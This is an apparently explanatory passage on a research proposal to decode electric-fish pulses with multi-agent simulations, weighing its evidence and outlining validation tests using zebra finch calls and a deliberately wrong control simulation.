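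The simulated fish behaved like real fish in several ways. The gaps between their pulses were mostly short, with a few very long ones. They also pulsed less when they could use their neighbours' pulses to sense their surroundings, a behaviour the researchers call freeloading. The sensor for distant pulses raised pulse rates only when food was scarce.

In another test, the researchers put fish A in a patch of food and fish B within range of its pulses. B reached the patch more often when it was the dominant fish, and much less often when the researchers removed A. But removing A takes away its body and its bites as well as its pulses. A stricter test would keep A in place and silence it, or replace its pulses with others. Even if the pulses did guide B, they might be cues rather than signals, because A could be emitting them only to find its own food.

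The plan relies on the assumption that if simulated and real pulses have similar statistics, they also have similar uses. Similar gaps between pulses are weak evidence of similar use, just as a Zipf slope is weak evidence of meaning. Two pairs of agents with identical rewards can reach opposite codes, so simulated fish might use a burst of pulses as a threat while real fish use it to give way. The risk is smaller for signals that depend on the body. Both simulated and real fish have to pulse more to sense more, so the code depends less on chance.

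The simulation must also resemble a real fish's life closely enough, but it doesn't yet include predators or differences between the sexes. *Data-driven simulator of multi-animal behavior with unknown dynamics* (2025) describes how hard it is to represent animals' complex movement in conventional simulators. *Jevolution* (2026), a framework for studying communication among animal-like agents, states that results from other simulations don't show that its own agents are realistic.

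The proposal does not seem to have led to a translation of real fish pulses so far. Singh announced in October 2025 that a workshop had accepted the proposal and two related abstracts, and in November the team still left the translation for future work. The simulation may still be useful because it suggests experiments that researchers could try on real fish. Harvard (2025) reports that the laboratory also hopes to learn from the fish about intelligence in groups of artificial agents.

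### Testing whether a method carries over

A decoding method that works on agents may rely on something that animal data lack, such as clean symbols or a complete record of what the sender saw. Researchers could test for this by making the agents' data as poor as field data. They would keep a few hundred messages, add noise, hide where each symbol starts and ends, and delete most of the context. They could then rank five decoding methods by how well each recovered the messages' known meanings.

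Researchers would next run the same five methods, with the same settings, on unlabelled zebra finch calls. The finches that sorted calls to earn seeds have already shown which calls they group together, so each method could be scored against the birds' choices. If success on agents and success on finches were unrelated, the five methods would rank in the same order on both only once in 120 times. The scores would cover only the grouping of calls, and one species wouldn't be enough. But matching rankings across several species would justify using agents to choose methods for whales.

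The fish proposal needs a different comparison. The researchers could build a second simulation that is deliberately wrong, such as one with unlimited food and no dominance, and adjust it until the gaps between its pulses had the same distribution as those between real ones. Translators based on each simulation would predict how a real fish will respond to particular sequences of pulses, and the researchers would test the predictions by playing those sequences in a tank. If the translator based on the wrong simulation did just as well, the realistic simulation would have contributed nothing to the translation.
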